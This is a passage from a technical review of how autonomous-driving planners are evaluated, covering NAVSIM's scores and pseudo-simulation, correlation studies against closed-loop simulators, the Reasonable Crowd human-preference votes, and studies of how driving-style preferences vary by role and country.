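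Removing scenes where the human driver scores low gets rid of faulty labels, but it can also remove the scene with the truck. Suppose the recorded driver stayed stopped behind the truck when PDM-Closed, the reference planner for progress, could have passed it. The driver's progress is then 0 and the PDMS is 7/12, or 58 out of 100, so NAVSIM drops the scene. The benchmark therefore omits the scenes where its score conflicts most with human driving, which would be the most useful for validating the score as a specification.

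To check PDMS against closed-loop driving, the developers ran 151 planners through 396 scenarios in nuPlan's simulator. Of these, 37 followed rules and 114 had learned from data. PDMS was a better guide to the closed-loop score than nuPlan's open-loop score was, both overall and within each of the five types of planner. They also varied the conditions:

- Shortening the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4 brought the two scores closer together.
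- So did letting the planner revise its plan only twice a second instead of ten times.
- Extending the PDMS test to as much as eight seconds also helped.
- Making the other vehicles react to the ego vehicle had little effect.

These results suggest that the two tests differ more because errors build up over time than because other drivers react. But the reactive vehicles followed the IDM, so the test could not reveal much about how drivers negotiate with each other.

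The number of planners also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 114 learned planners used only 19 designs, each trained on six different selections of data, and planners that share a design are likely to behave alike.

### Follow-up scenes

A single plan cannot show whether a car recovers from its own mistakes. Cao and colleagues added a second stage, called pseudo-simulation, which became the test in NAVSIM's second version. They place the planner in positions the recorded car never occupied, but prepare all of these positions in advance.

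To prepare, the software marks possible starting points around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. The points are spaced every half metre sideways, up to two metres on each side, and every five metres along the road. The software then creates camera images for each point using 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from recorded images as a cloud of small, soft-edged shapes and can show it from new viewpoints. It also gives each point a plausible recent motion, taken from human driving.

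The planner first makes a plan from the real images. The software runs this plan for four seconds, scores it and notes where the car ends up. Other vehicles now react to the ego vehicle, though pedestrians still follow the recording. The planner then makes a new plan from every follow-up scene, and the software scores each of those too. Scenes that start close to the end of the first plan count most. Their weight is

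w = exp(−D² / 2σ²)

where D is the distance between the end of the first plan and the start of the follow-up scene. By default σ² is 0.1. The software divides the weights by their total, uses them to average the follow-up scores, and multiplies this average by the score of the first plan.

Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 metres from the start of three follow-up scenes. With distances in metres, the scenes get 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06 of the weight. If the planner scores 1, 0.5 and 0 in these scenes, the weighted average is 0.74 and the final score is 0.66. With equal weights, the final score would be 0.45. The zero in the third scene has little effect on the weighted score because the first plan ended farthest from that scene's start.

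Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, in 244 starting scenes and compared the results with eight-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan. They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when the two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. With both stages, r was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. In a linear fit, the two-stage scores therefore account for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores (r²), and the single-stage scores for about 70%. Average displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing distance-based scores with rule-based ones, and the second stage added a smaller amount.

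The second stage also takes less computing time than full simulation. With an average of 12 follow-up scenes, the planner runs 13 times, whereas an eight-second closed-loop simulation needs 80 runs. The 13 runs can happen in parallel because none depends on another's result. The validation scenes had about 17 follow-ups each, so the reduction there was closer to fourfold than sixfold. Even with a quarter of the follow-up scenes, the correlation stayed above 0.85.

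Rendering takes the most time, at one to two hours per scene, or 450 to 900 hours for the 450 starting scenes on the public leaderboard. Every planner can then use the same images, so a scene needs rendering only once. But a team that wants 100 new scenes with stopped trucks has to render those too.

The synthetic images themselves seem to lower scores only slightly. When Cao and colleagues tested a camera-based planner, trained on real images, on rendered versions of the original viewpoints, its score fell from 62.3 to 61.0. It fell to 44.2 when they moved the planner to the new starting points. The larger drop came from being out of position, which is the weakness the second stage is meant to expose.

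Pseudo-simulation is less suited to the truck scenario. If the recorded driver waited, the follow-up scenes start within two metres on either side of the waiting car. A planner that pulls into the oncoming lane ends its first plan about three metres to the side, where no scene starts. The scenes' weights must still add up to 1, so the nearest scene gets almost all the weight, even if that scene starts in the lane behind the truck. Adding starting points further out would not be enough, because the software discards those that break a multiplied rule, including the one against driving in an oncoming lane. The test can show how a planner begins to pass the truck, but is unlikely to show whether it can finish.

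The correlation of 0.89 is also for a shortened version of EPDMS. Cao and colleagues left out traffic-light compliance, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan could not measure them in closed loop. The study therefore provides no evidence about the lane-keeping term, which helps determine whether EPDMS scores waiting behind the truck higher than nudging past it.

### NAVSIM against Bench2Drive

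Both validation studies used nuPlan as the closed-loop reference. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch (2026) used Bench2Drive, which has a different simulator, routes and scoring formula. They collected published results for 15 driving systems rather than running new tests. Eight of these systems had both a PDMS and a Bench2Drive driving score. For displacement error, they used a separate table of seven systems.

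They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's places in the two lists. Two identical orders give 1 and two opposite orders give −1. These are the seven systems with a displacement error, ranked from best to worst on each test:

| System | Displacement error | Place | Driving score | Place | d² |
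|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 1 | 37.72 | 6 | 25 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 2 | 52.80 | 2 | 0 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 3 | 39.42 | 5 | 4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 4 | 65.89 | 1 | 9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 5 | 39.88 | 4 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 6 | 42.91 | 3 | 9 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 7 | 23.63 | 7 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 48, so ρ = 1 − 288/336 = 0.14. Wang and colleagues report −0.36. This would be 0.36 if both lists ran from best to worst, but their published figures don't produce that value. Either value is consistent with their conclusion that displacement error has no significant correlation with closed-loop driving.

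Seven systems are too few to establish much more than that. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than three-quarters of the time. To pass the usual 5% significance test, the correlation would have to be about 0.79 or higher, or about −0.79 or lower. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with both strong agreement and strong disagreement.

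Removing one system can also change the sign of ρ. Without TCP, which comes last on both tests, the sum of d² is still 48, but n falls to 6 and ρ drops to −0.37. Small differences in the driving score can also change ρ substantially. Wang and colleagues put the variation between repeated CARLA runs of the same system at about 5 points, and four of the seven systems lie within 5.2 points of each other. If the driving-score order of those four had been reversed, ρ would have been 0.75.

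The better evidence against displacement error therefore comes from the larger studies in nuPlan. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five systems in a simulation built on real traffic. VAD had the lowest displacement error, but UniAD drove best in closed loop. The camera-free network from Zhai and colleagues, which had done so well on nuScenes, came last on both tests. When scenes are varied enough, displacement error may still identify a very poor planner, even if it can't rank the good ones. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Guan, Liu and colleagues also conclude that displacement metrics alone give limited evidence of safe driving.

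PDMS did much better than displacement error:

| System | PDMS | Place | Progress sub-score | Driving score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 91.3 | 83.02 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 88.6 | 89.15 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 84.3 | 66.77 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 82.3 | 76.15 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 81.8 | 73.86 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 81.9 | 61.71 | 6 |
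| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 78.7 | 59.95 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 78.8 | 45.81 | 8 |

Here ρ is 0.90. A value that high would rarely arise by chance, even with eight systems, but the rough confidence interval is wide, from about 0.55 to 0.98. In three of the 28 possible pairs, the system with the higher PDMS has the lower driving score. SparseDriveV2 overtakes DriveSuprim in closed loop, and SafeDrive falls behind both VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt.

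### Why SafeDrive falls

SafeDrive has the highest scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and keeping a safe time to collision, but Wang and colleagues argue that it is too cautious. In NAVSIM, a slightly slow planner loses a little progress over four seconds. On a long closed-loop route, the same slowness could make it miss a green light, wait through the red and fall further behind, until it collects penalties for slow driving and runs out of time. Wang and colleagues call this the snowball effect, and recommend that NAVSIM add a penalty for driving too slowly.

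The mechanism is plausible, but their own data don't support it well here. By their description, the driving scores in this comparison leave out slow-driving penalties, which Bench2Drive reports separately as efficiency, and the time limit is looser. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than the two systems that overtook it, scoring 84.3 against 82.3 for VADv2 and 81.8 for Hydra-NeXt. Caution could still have stopped SafeDrive from finishing some routes, for instance if it never found a large enough gap in traffic. Ordinary variation between runs may also explain the three reversals, since the gaps in driving score are between 6 and 9.4 points, not much more than the 5 points by which one system's score can vary.

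Changing how Bench2Drive scores slow driving can also change a system's score by as much as these gaps. Hydra-NeXt scores 73.86 when slow driving is reported separately and 65.89 when the score includes penalties for it. The lower score would put it just below SafeDrive if SafeDrive's score stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues also tested which part of PDMS best predicts closed-loop results. Progress had the highest correlation, at 0.83, followed by staying on the drivable area at 0.71, time to collision at 0.59 and avoiding collisions at 0.45. This order depends on SafeDrive. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.93 for staying on the drivable area and 0.89 for progress, so the order is weak evidence that a benchmark should reward progress more and safety less. Collision scores are also hard to use for ranking because all eight systems lie between 97.8 and 99.5, although a planner that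 hit something in a fifth of all scenes would still score clearly lower.

They found that multiplying the scores for collisions, drivable area and progress gives the same correlation as the full PDMS, which also includes time to collision and comfort. Comfort could not have helped, since every system scored at least 99.9 on it. A comfort rule may still prevent future planners from braking violently, so this result is a reason to simplify a ranking but not to remove the rule from a specification.

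More systems weaken the main result. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists both scores for three further systems:

| System | PDMS | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 64.96 |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.02 |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.84 |

EvaDrive has the highest PDMS of all eleven systems but only the seventh-highest driving score. Adding the three systems to Wang and colleagues' eight lowers ρ from 0.90 to 0.63. The larger comparison is rougher, because nobody has checked that each system had the same configuration on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues excluded some systems for this reason, and acknowledge that differences in training data or network design may remain among their eight. Still, three extra systems reduce the correlation so much that it is not a secure basis for replacing closed-loop tests.

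The correlation is also least useful for comparing systems with similar scores, which is where researchers most need it. WoTE and Hydra-NeXt differ by 0.3 points in PDMS and by 12 in driving score. Yang and colleagues list a PDMS for 15 systems built on large pretrained models, and 14 of those scores lie between 89.1 and 91.7. In *NAVSIM*'s own experiments, retraining one planner from a different random starting point changed its PDMS by about half a point. PDMS can separate a poor planner from a good one, but many differences on a current leaderboard are too small to predict which system would drive better in simulation.

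### When both tests share the same rules

A high correlation means that two tests tend to put planners in the same order, but both tests can still reward the wrong driving. Suppose nuPlan and NAVSIM each added a rule that gives a score of zero to any car that crosses a lane line. On both tests, planners that wait behind the truck forever would rise and planners that pass it safely would fall. The correlation might even increase, although both scores would have become worse specifications.

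The risk is considerable here because the tests are closely related. *NAVSIM* describes PDMS as "an efficient reimplementation of the nuPlan closed-loop score metric", so the 2024 validation compared two versions of much the same rules, one applied to a single plan and the other to a complete run. This was a sensible way to find out how much is lost by scoring only a single plan, but any fault in the shared rules would affect both scores and leave the correlation intact. For example, neither score checked stop signs or traffic lights, so a planner that ignored them would lose no points directly on either test.

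PDMS takes its scoring function from PDM-Closed, and 12 of the 37 rule-based planners in the 2024 validation were versions of PDM-Closed, which makes the overlap larger. A planner that optimises the rules the two tests share should do well on both, whatever people think of its driving.

Bench2Drive is a more independent check, since its driving score comes from route completion and penalties for infractions. But agreement with that score doesn't show that the score's own weights are right. None of these studies compared its results with how the same planners performed on real roads, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that pseudo-simulation predicts real-road performance.

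All the studies also varied the planner and kept the scoring fixed, whereas comparing specifications requires the reverse. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which adding data and computing power to one family of planners reduced open-loop errors, and closed-loop failures fell predictably with them. The relationship broke down between families. Open-loop tests may therefore predict closed-loop results more dependably when the planner's design stays the same. But the relationship might not hold when researchers change what the planner is supposed to do instead of giving it more data.

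A team could test this by running one planner under ten specifications, once with pseudo-simulation and once in closed loop. The team would still need an independent standard for judging the driving, such as which runs people prefer.

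## Crowd preferences between ways of driving

The Reasonable Crowd dataset supplies such a standard for a limited set of situations, in the form of people's votes on pairs of runs.

### How the votes were collected

Helou and colleagues created 576 runs through 92 scenarios, about six for each. They built some scenarios by hand and selected others from the many that their company's traffic simulator had generated, looking for situations that force a trade-off between driving rules. Many of the runs show poor driving. The average run breaks four of the 14 rules they tested, and only about 4% of runs break none.

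The researchers turned the runs into 3D videos and showed them in pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers picked the video in each pair with the more reasonable driving. They needed more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rating of at least 97%, and more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, which the researchers estimated from a questionnaire. Workers also had to pass a test of easy pairs. Such a test removes careless workers, but it can also remove people who sincerely disagree with the researchers about which pairs are easy.

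Sixty-five annotators compared 1,682 pairs and cast 40,560 votes, an average of 24 per pair, although some pairs received only 14 and others 34.

### From votes to labels

To score a specification, the researchers needed a single verdict for each pair. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every run a positive score s. The model assumes that the probability of someone preferring run 1 to run 2 is

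P = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Software finds the scores that best fit the votes, and the run with the higher score gets the label "more reasonable". If a scenario had only two runs and 10 of 14 people chose the second, the second run's score would be 2.5 times the first's. With three or more runs, the scores have to fit the votes on all the pairs, so the scores of two runs may not match the votes on that pair.

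Suppose ten people judge three runs in which a car comes up behind the stopped truck. In one the car waits, in another it passes with plenty of room, and in the third it passes much too close. Six people rank waiting above both passes, and the other four rank it below both. Nine of the ten prefer the pass with plenty of room to the close one.

| Pair | Votes | Votes the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
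| waiting against the roomy pass | 6 to 4 | 4.6 to 5.4 |
| waiting against the close pass | 6 to 4 | 7.4 to 2.6 |
| the roomy pass against the close pass | 9 to 1 | 7.6 to 2.4 |

The best-fitting scores are about 3.2 for the roomy pass, 2.8 for waiting and 1 for the close pass. The roomy pass therefore gets the better label, even though six of the ten people preferred waiting. When every pair has the same number of votes, the model ranks runs by their total votes, and the roomy pass received 13 to waiting's 12. A specification that ranks waiting first would lose a point despite agreeing with the majority. This is most likely to happen where people are closely divided. Helou and colleagues published the votes as well as the labels, so readers can count how often it happens in their data.

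*Judging with Confidence* (2025), which concerns human ratings of text written by language models, also points out that fitting Bradley-Terry in this way treats differing judgements as noisy estimates of one true preference. The paper instead draws on research that finds disagreement on subjective tasks to be real and reproducible. In the truck example, the four people who dislike waiting understood the video but give more weight to progress, and a single label discards that information.

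### How well the specifications matched the labels

The 14 rules cover collisions with people and with vehicles, leaving the drivable area, clearance from pedestrians and other vehicles, slowing down for people in the car's path, yielding, keeping to the correct side of the road, the speed limit and staying in lane. Experts wrote the rules and arranged them in a rulebook without seeing the dataset. Helou and colleagues compared this rulebook with models that learned from the votes how to combine the same 14 violation scores. Logistic regression learns a weight for each rule and adds up the weighted scores. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the scores, and a random forest returns the majority answer from many such trees.

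The researchers trained the models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had served as the test set. They kept all the pairs from one scenario in the same fifth, so no model was tested on a scenario it had been trained on. They repeated this ten times with different splits.

The rulebook gave no ranking for 118 pairs of runs. In most of these, one run came too close to a vehicle on the right and the other to a vehicle on the left, and the experts had not ranked the rules for right and left clearance against each other. A small decision tree trained on the data supplied the missing rankings.

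| Model | Agreement with the labels | Annotators who agreed with the labels more often than the model |
|---|---|---|
| random forest | 82.3% ± 2.4 | 61% |
| logistic regression | 79.1% ± 2.5 | 71% |
| rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% ± 2.8 | 76% |
| decision tree | 76.4% ± 3.5 | 77% |

On the 1,564 pairs it could rank, the rulebook alone agreed with 78.9% of the labels. The two rulebook figures imply that the tree agreed with the labels on roughly 70% of the other 118, so the pairs the experts' rules left unranked were harder than average.

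These results don't establish which specification is best. The ranges for the random forest (79.9% to 84.7%) and the rulebook (75.6% to 81.2%) overlap. A direct comparison, counting only the pairs on which the two disagree, would be more sensitive. Even then, the 1,682 pairs would not all be independent evidence, because pairs from the same scenario share a street and traffic, and a specification that mishandles one scenario may get a dozen pairs wrong for the same reason.

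The median annotator agreed with 84.1% of the labels, but a specification could score higher. Each label pools about 24 votes, one per annotator, so a specification that captured the shared view well could agree with the labels more often than almost any individual does.

### Disputed pairs

Helou and colleagues measured how far annotators agreed on a pair with

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for each run. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1. If 10 of 14 people choose the same run, a is 6/14, or 0.43. Accuracy rises steeply with agreement:

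| Agreement a | Share of votes for the more popular run | Pairs | Random forest | Logistic regression | Rulebook with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| above 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| above 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
| above 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| above 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% |

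On the most disputed pairs, the specifications do little better than chance. This is hardly a fault, since a few different voters could have reversed many of those labels. The errors in the bottom row, where at least nine in ten people agreed, are more worrying. The rulebook with its tree contradicted the label on 13% of these pairs (about 100), and the random forest did so on about 50. Human disagreement can't explain these errors, so a developer should examine them first.

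An overall accuracy figure therefore depends on how many disputed pairs a dataset contains. Dropping every pair with an agreement of 0.4 or less would have raised the random forest's accuracy from 82% to about 87% without changing any verdicts. Sun and colleagues removed ambiguous pairs by hand from another set of driving preferences, arguing that forcing a choice between two equally reasonable trajectories adds noise. One trajectory they considered reasonable in the removed pairs crosses a double yellow line because of a stopped truck. Removing such pairs gives a cleaner test of whether a score identifies bad driving, but it also removes the trade-offs that a specification most needs to resolve, so the full distribution of votes is worth keeping alongside the filtered set.

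Helou and colleagues trained their models only on which run in each pair was better, but the models' confidence still tended to be higher on pairs where people agreed. The correlation between confidence and agreement was 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the random forest. A strict rulebook has no comparable measure of confidence.

### Cases that matter more than the averages

In one pair of runs, the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 judged the collision with the vehicle more reasonable. The rulebook also ranked it higher, because its top rule was to avoid collisions with people. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the collision with the pedestrian higher. An error on one pair barely affects an accuracy of 82.3%, but few people would accept a specification that ranks hitting a pedestrian above hitting a vehicle.

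The logistic regression's error reflects a familiar weakness of weighted sums. Helou and colleagues considered giving pairs with collisions more weight in training, but noted that about 14% of the pairs already contained one. They say the rulebook is arguably better than the random forest in this respect, despite its lower accuracy. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about safety that the accuracy percentages don't measure.

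Strict priority fails for a different pair of runs. In one run the car comes far too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other it keeps more room by straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Under the rulebook, staying on the correct side of the road takes priority over clearance on the right, so the first run ranks higher, but all 14 annotators chose the second. Swapping the two rules would fix this pair but would also let a car drive well into the oncoming lane to gain a few centimetres of clearance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of the higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

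The votes exposed faults in individual rules too:

- In one pair, the car either changes lane to stay away from a pedestrian who is off the road or carries on in its lane. The rulebook preferred the lane change. All 14 annotators preferred carrying on, which suggests that the required clearance was too large.
- In another, the car passes a pedestrian on the road either slowly or much faster. The slower run had the worse violation score for clearance, but 33 of 34 annotators preferred it, so the rule needed to take more account of speed.
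- In a third, someone is crossing at a crosswalk, and 13 of 20 annotators preferred one of the two runs. Here the researchers found that they had no rule about yielding to pedestrians at a crosswalk.

Leaving rules unranked can also be a fault. The experts had no preference between the rules for clearance on the left and clearance on the right, but 11 of 14 crowd annotators chose the same run from a pair that traded one against the other.

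Each of these pairs points to a different repair: changing a threshold, correcting a formula, adding a missing rule or adding a missing priority. The overall accuracy would be the same whichever fault had caused the errors. For a team still writing its specification, these diagnoses are the most useful product of the dataset, and they come from watching the videos. Helou and colleagues recommend that future annotators also comment on each choice, which would have helped with the crosswalk, where the votes alone don't show what people disliked.

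### The same votes, five years later

Chang and colleagues tested their ScenicRules rulebook on these pairs in 2026, using the same labelling method but leaving out their rules on progress and passenger comfort because of the dataset's limitations. Its agreement was 80.9%, give or take 1.8 points, compared with 78.4% for the earlier rulebook and its tree. The newer rulebook had no gaps for a trained model to fill and was not fitted to the votes, so the 1.8 points can only come from which scenarios were in each test. The choice of test scenarios can therefore shift the result by almost as much as the 2.5-point improvement over the earlier rulebook.

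They then adjusted thresholds, such as the minimum clearance, to fit the votes. They kept training and test scenarios separate, as the 2021 study did, and reached 81.8%. The separation makes this a fair test of the adjustment, but the 0.9-point gain is half the error range.

In a third experiment, Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical rules at the top and looked for the best order of the other four groups in each scenario separately. Agreement rose to 85.1% when they swapped only neighbouring groups, and to 86.0% when they could swap any two. They conclude that human preferences depend on context.

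That conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The method chooses the order that best fits a scenario's labels, and the paper describes no held-out pairs to check the choice on. Four groups can be arranged in 24 ways, and an average scenario has only 18 pairs. Picking the best of 24 orders can't lower the score on the pairs used to pick it, and will usually raise it a little by luck. The five-point gain amounts to 84 pairs across 92 scenarios, or less than one extra pair per scenario. A proper test would choose the order from some of a scenario's runs and check it on the others. To be useful in a car, the method would also need a way to choose the right order for a new street.

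Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement, about 20% of pairs, to variation in human judgement. A reason for caution about this explanation is that the earlier rulebook's largest group of errors came from pairs on which people almost all agreed.

### The same accuracy for different reasons

A specification's accuracy reveals little about which rules decide its verdicts. When Chang and colleagues changed how they sorted nearby vehicles, the deciding rule changed in 251 pairs, or 15% of the dataset, but the verdict changed in only 23. Accuracy rose from 80.97% to 81.63%, a net gain of 11 pairs, which implies that about 17 of the changed verdicts became right and 6 became wrong.

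The reasons behind a ranking matter when a specification is applied to a new situation. Suppose two rulebooks both rank waiting behind the truck above a particular pass, one because the car crosses the line and the other because it comes too close to an oncoming vehicle. Both get the same score on that pair. With no oncoming vehicle, the first would still reject the pass, but the second would allow it. A dataset can distinguish them only if it includes a pair without oncoming traffic, and 92 scenarios can't cover every such variation.

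With 14 rules there are 91 pairs to rank, and some hardly ever conflict in the data. Vehicle clearance and lane keeping were the rules most often broken, while collisions and violations of pedestrian clearance were much rarer. A specification could badly misrank the pairs that rarely conflict and lose very little accuracy. Anyone comparing specifications on these votes should therefore publish each one's percentage accuracy, the pairs of driving examples on which the specifications differ, and the rule that decided each pair.

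### What the videos leave out

The scenarios take place in sunny weather on two simple maps, one of an urban area with four-way intersections and the other of a small suburb. There are no traffic lights, stop signs, bicycles or reversing cars. Other traffic also does not react to the car, so in a video of a car edging out past the truck, an oncoming driver would never slow down to let it through. Annotators may therefore judge the manoeuvre more harshly than they would on a real street.

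Helou and colleagues also acknowledge that comfort and speed are difficult to judge from a simulation. People noticed the large difference in speed beside the pedestrian, but a video can't convey what hard braking feels like to a passenger. The images were also flawed and didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. When the crowd preferred a run with a collision, some voters may have missed it.

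None of the 14 rules concerns progress, and this gap matters most in the case of the truck. A car that waits at a proper distance breaks no rule, while one that passes breaks at least the rule on staying in lane. The 2021 rulebook would therefore rank waiting above passing, however long the wait. If people preferred passing, reordering the rules couldn't make the rulebook agree with them. Chang and colleagues had a progress rule but left it out of this comparison. Neither result therefore shows how a specification should rank progress against lane keeping, which is the choice the car faces with the truck.

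### Whether passengers want what observers want

The annotators judged the driving on a screen, with nothing at stake. People in the car or on the street might answer differently, and experiments on unavoidable crashes suggest that they do. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned 325 people to imagine themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car could either hit an obstacle and kill its one passenger or hit and kill one, two, five or ten pedestrians. For every number of pedestrians, the passenger group was least willing to sacrifice the passenger and the pedestrian group was most willing. All three groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians grew. With five or ten pedestrians, the pedestrian and observer groups no longer differed significantly.

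*Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* found a similar split. Passengers were less likely than pedestrians or observers to want the car to swerve off a cliff, and detached observers seemed less confident in their judgements. These situations are imagined and very rare, so the size of the differences can't be applied to everyday driving. But Mayer and colleagues assigned roles at random, which means that the role itself changed the answers, so a crowd of observers can't represent everyone affected.

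Evidence on ordinary driving comes from simulators. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked whether people want a car that copies their driving. Fifteen students first drove a course. On a later day, they rode through parts of it as passengers with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that participants would not recognise their own drive.

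On average, the participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, though this preference was clear in only two of the four tasks. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify that style correctly. The statistical test counted each task separately, so about 60 comparisons came from only 15 people. The simulator also didn't move, which may have made speed harder to feel.

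*Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) used a moving simulator. Its 24 participants found a defensive human style more comfortable than an aggressive human style or one produced by machine learning. When participants rated how natural the driving felt, defined as how close it was to their own, those who enjoy risk and excitement rated the aggressive style higher. The wording of the question can therefore change which style rates highest, so asking which is "more reasonable", as in the Reasonable Crowd, may not give the same answer as asking which is "more comfortable".

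Studies disagree about whether people prefer a car that drives as they do. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) describes earlier studies as converging on benefits from a car that mimics its driver. The results of Basu and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement, since people tend to like a style they believe is their own, whether or not it is. If so, recordings of how people drive are a poor substitute for asking them how they want to be driven. A planner that scores well for matching a human driver could still be more aggressive than that person would want as a passenger.

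The written comments that Helou and colleagues recommend may miss some of the reasons for a preference, because people can evidently react to a difference they are unable to describe. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants rode in a simulator with driving styles that responded differently to oncoming traffic. Only 15% noticed clear differences between the styles, 65% noticed some and 20% noticed none, yet their ratings of how relaxed they felt differed significantly from style to style.

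### Preferences in different countries

The study closest to the truck case is *Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles* (2021). People in China, Germany, Japan and the United States read short descriptions of an automated car that either overtook or stayed in its lane, with high or low hindrance to another driver. They rated how acceptable the decision was.

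| Country | Response |
|---|---|
| United States and Germany | rejected decisions that hindered others a lot; preferred overtaking when the hindrance was low |
| Japan | rejected decisions that hindered others |
| China | high acceptance, with no significant difference between the four situations |

A specification that lets the car pass the truck when an oncoming driver only has to slow down slightly might suit people in Boston but annoy people in Tokyo. The Chinese result is harder to interpret because participants may have had no strong preference, or they may have tended to rate everything highly. Asking them to choose between two runs, as in the Reasonable Crowd, would help distinguish these explanations.

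Other surveys find national differences too. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Japanese respondents favoured giving priority to pedestrians much more strongly than British ones. The paper offers several possible causes, including communal values, news coverage of accidents involving elderly drivers and lower car ownership, but doesn't establish which of them explain the difference. In *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, Tolbert and Nojoumian (2025) report clear differences between countries in a survey of 157 people in the United States, Germany and Panama, but the samples of 41 to 64 people per country are too small to generalise to each country's drivers.

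None of these studies showed people in different countries the same pairs of runs, so nobody knows how many of the Reasonable Crowd's labels would change outside North America. Finding out would take fairly little work, because a new crowd could vote on the existing videos. If Japanese annotators reversed the labels mainly in scenarios where the ego vehicle holds up another driver, a developer would know which priorities to change for Japan.

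## Expert ratings and AI judges of driving

The votes in the Reasonable Crowd apply only to runs that people have watched, so each new trajectory from a planner needs another video and another two dozen paid judges. Two newer approaches extend human judgement to trajectories that nobody has seen. Waymo asks experts to rate three trajectories in each scene and scores a new plan by how close it is to them. Researchers at NVIDIA train AI models to judge plans.

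### Three rated trajectories per scene

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) released 4,021 segments of real driving, each 20 seconds long, selected for rare events such as a rider falling off a scooter, furniture on the road or a flock of birds. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs, software picked out 0.1% of the miles and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. The web page for Waymo's accompanying competition, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency as 0.003%.

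Xu and colleagues had two objections to using NAVSIM's rules in such scenes. The rules need the position and movement of every obstacle, which nobody can mark precisely for a flock of birds. They also penalise a car for leaving the road, even if it does so to avoid a crash. The researchers therefore collected ratings:

1. A labeller watches the recording and picks the moment when the critical event becomes visible and the car starts to respond.
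2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually keeps fewer than 12.
3. The labeller selects three. At least one must be appropriate, and the other two should behave differently.
4. The labeller rates each from 0 to 10.

As in the Reasonable Crowd videos, the other road users don't react to the car.

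### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a new plan with the three rated trajectories at two moments, three and five seconds ahead. Each rated trajectory has a *trust region*, a rectangle around its position at that moment. For a car travelling at 11 m/s or more, the limits are:

| Moment | Sideways limit | Limit along the road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
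| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

Below 1.4 m/s the limits are half as large, and between these speeds they grow in a straight line. If s is the rating of a trajectory, the plan earns from it

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

where m is the larger of two ratios, the plan's sideways distance divided by the sideways limit and its distance along the road divided by that limit. Inside the trust region m is at most 1, so the plan earns the full rating. Outside, the score falls quickly. The software takes the best result from the three trajectories at each moment and averages the two moments. A plan far from all three trajectories gets 4. The benchmark score is the average over 11 types of scenario.

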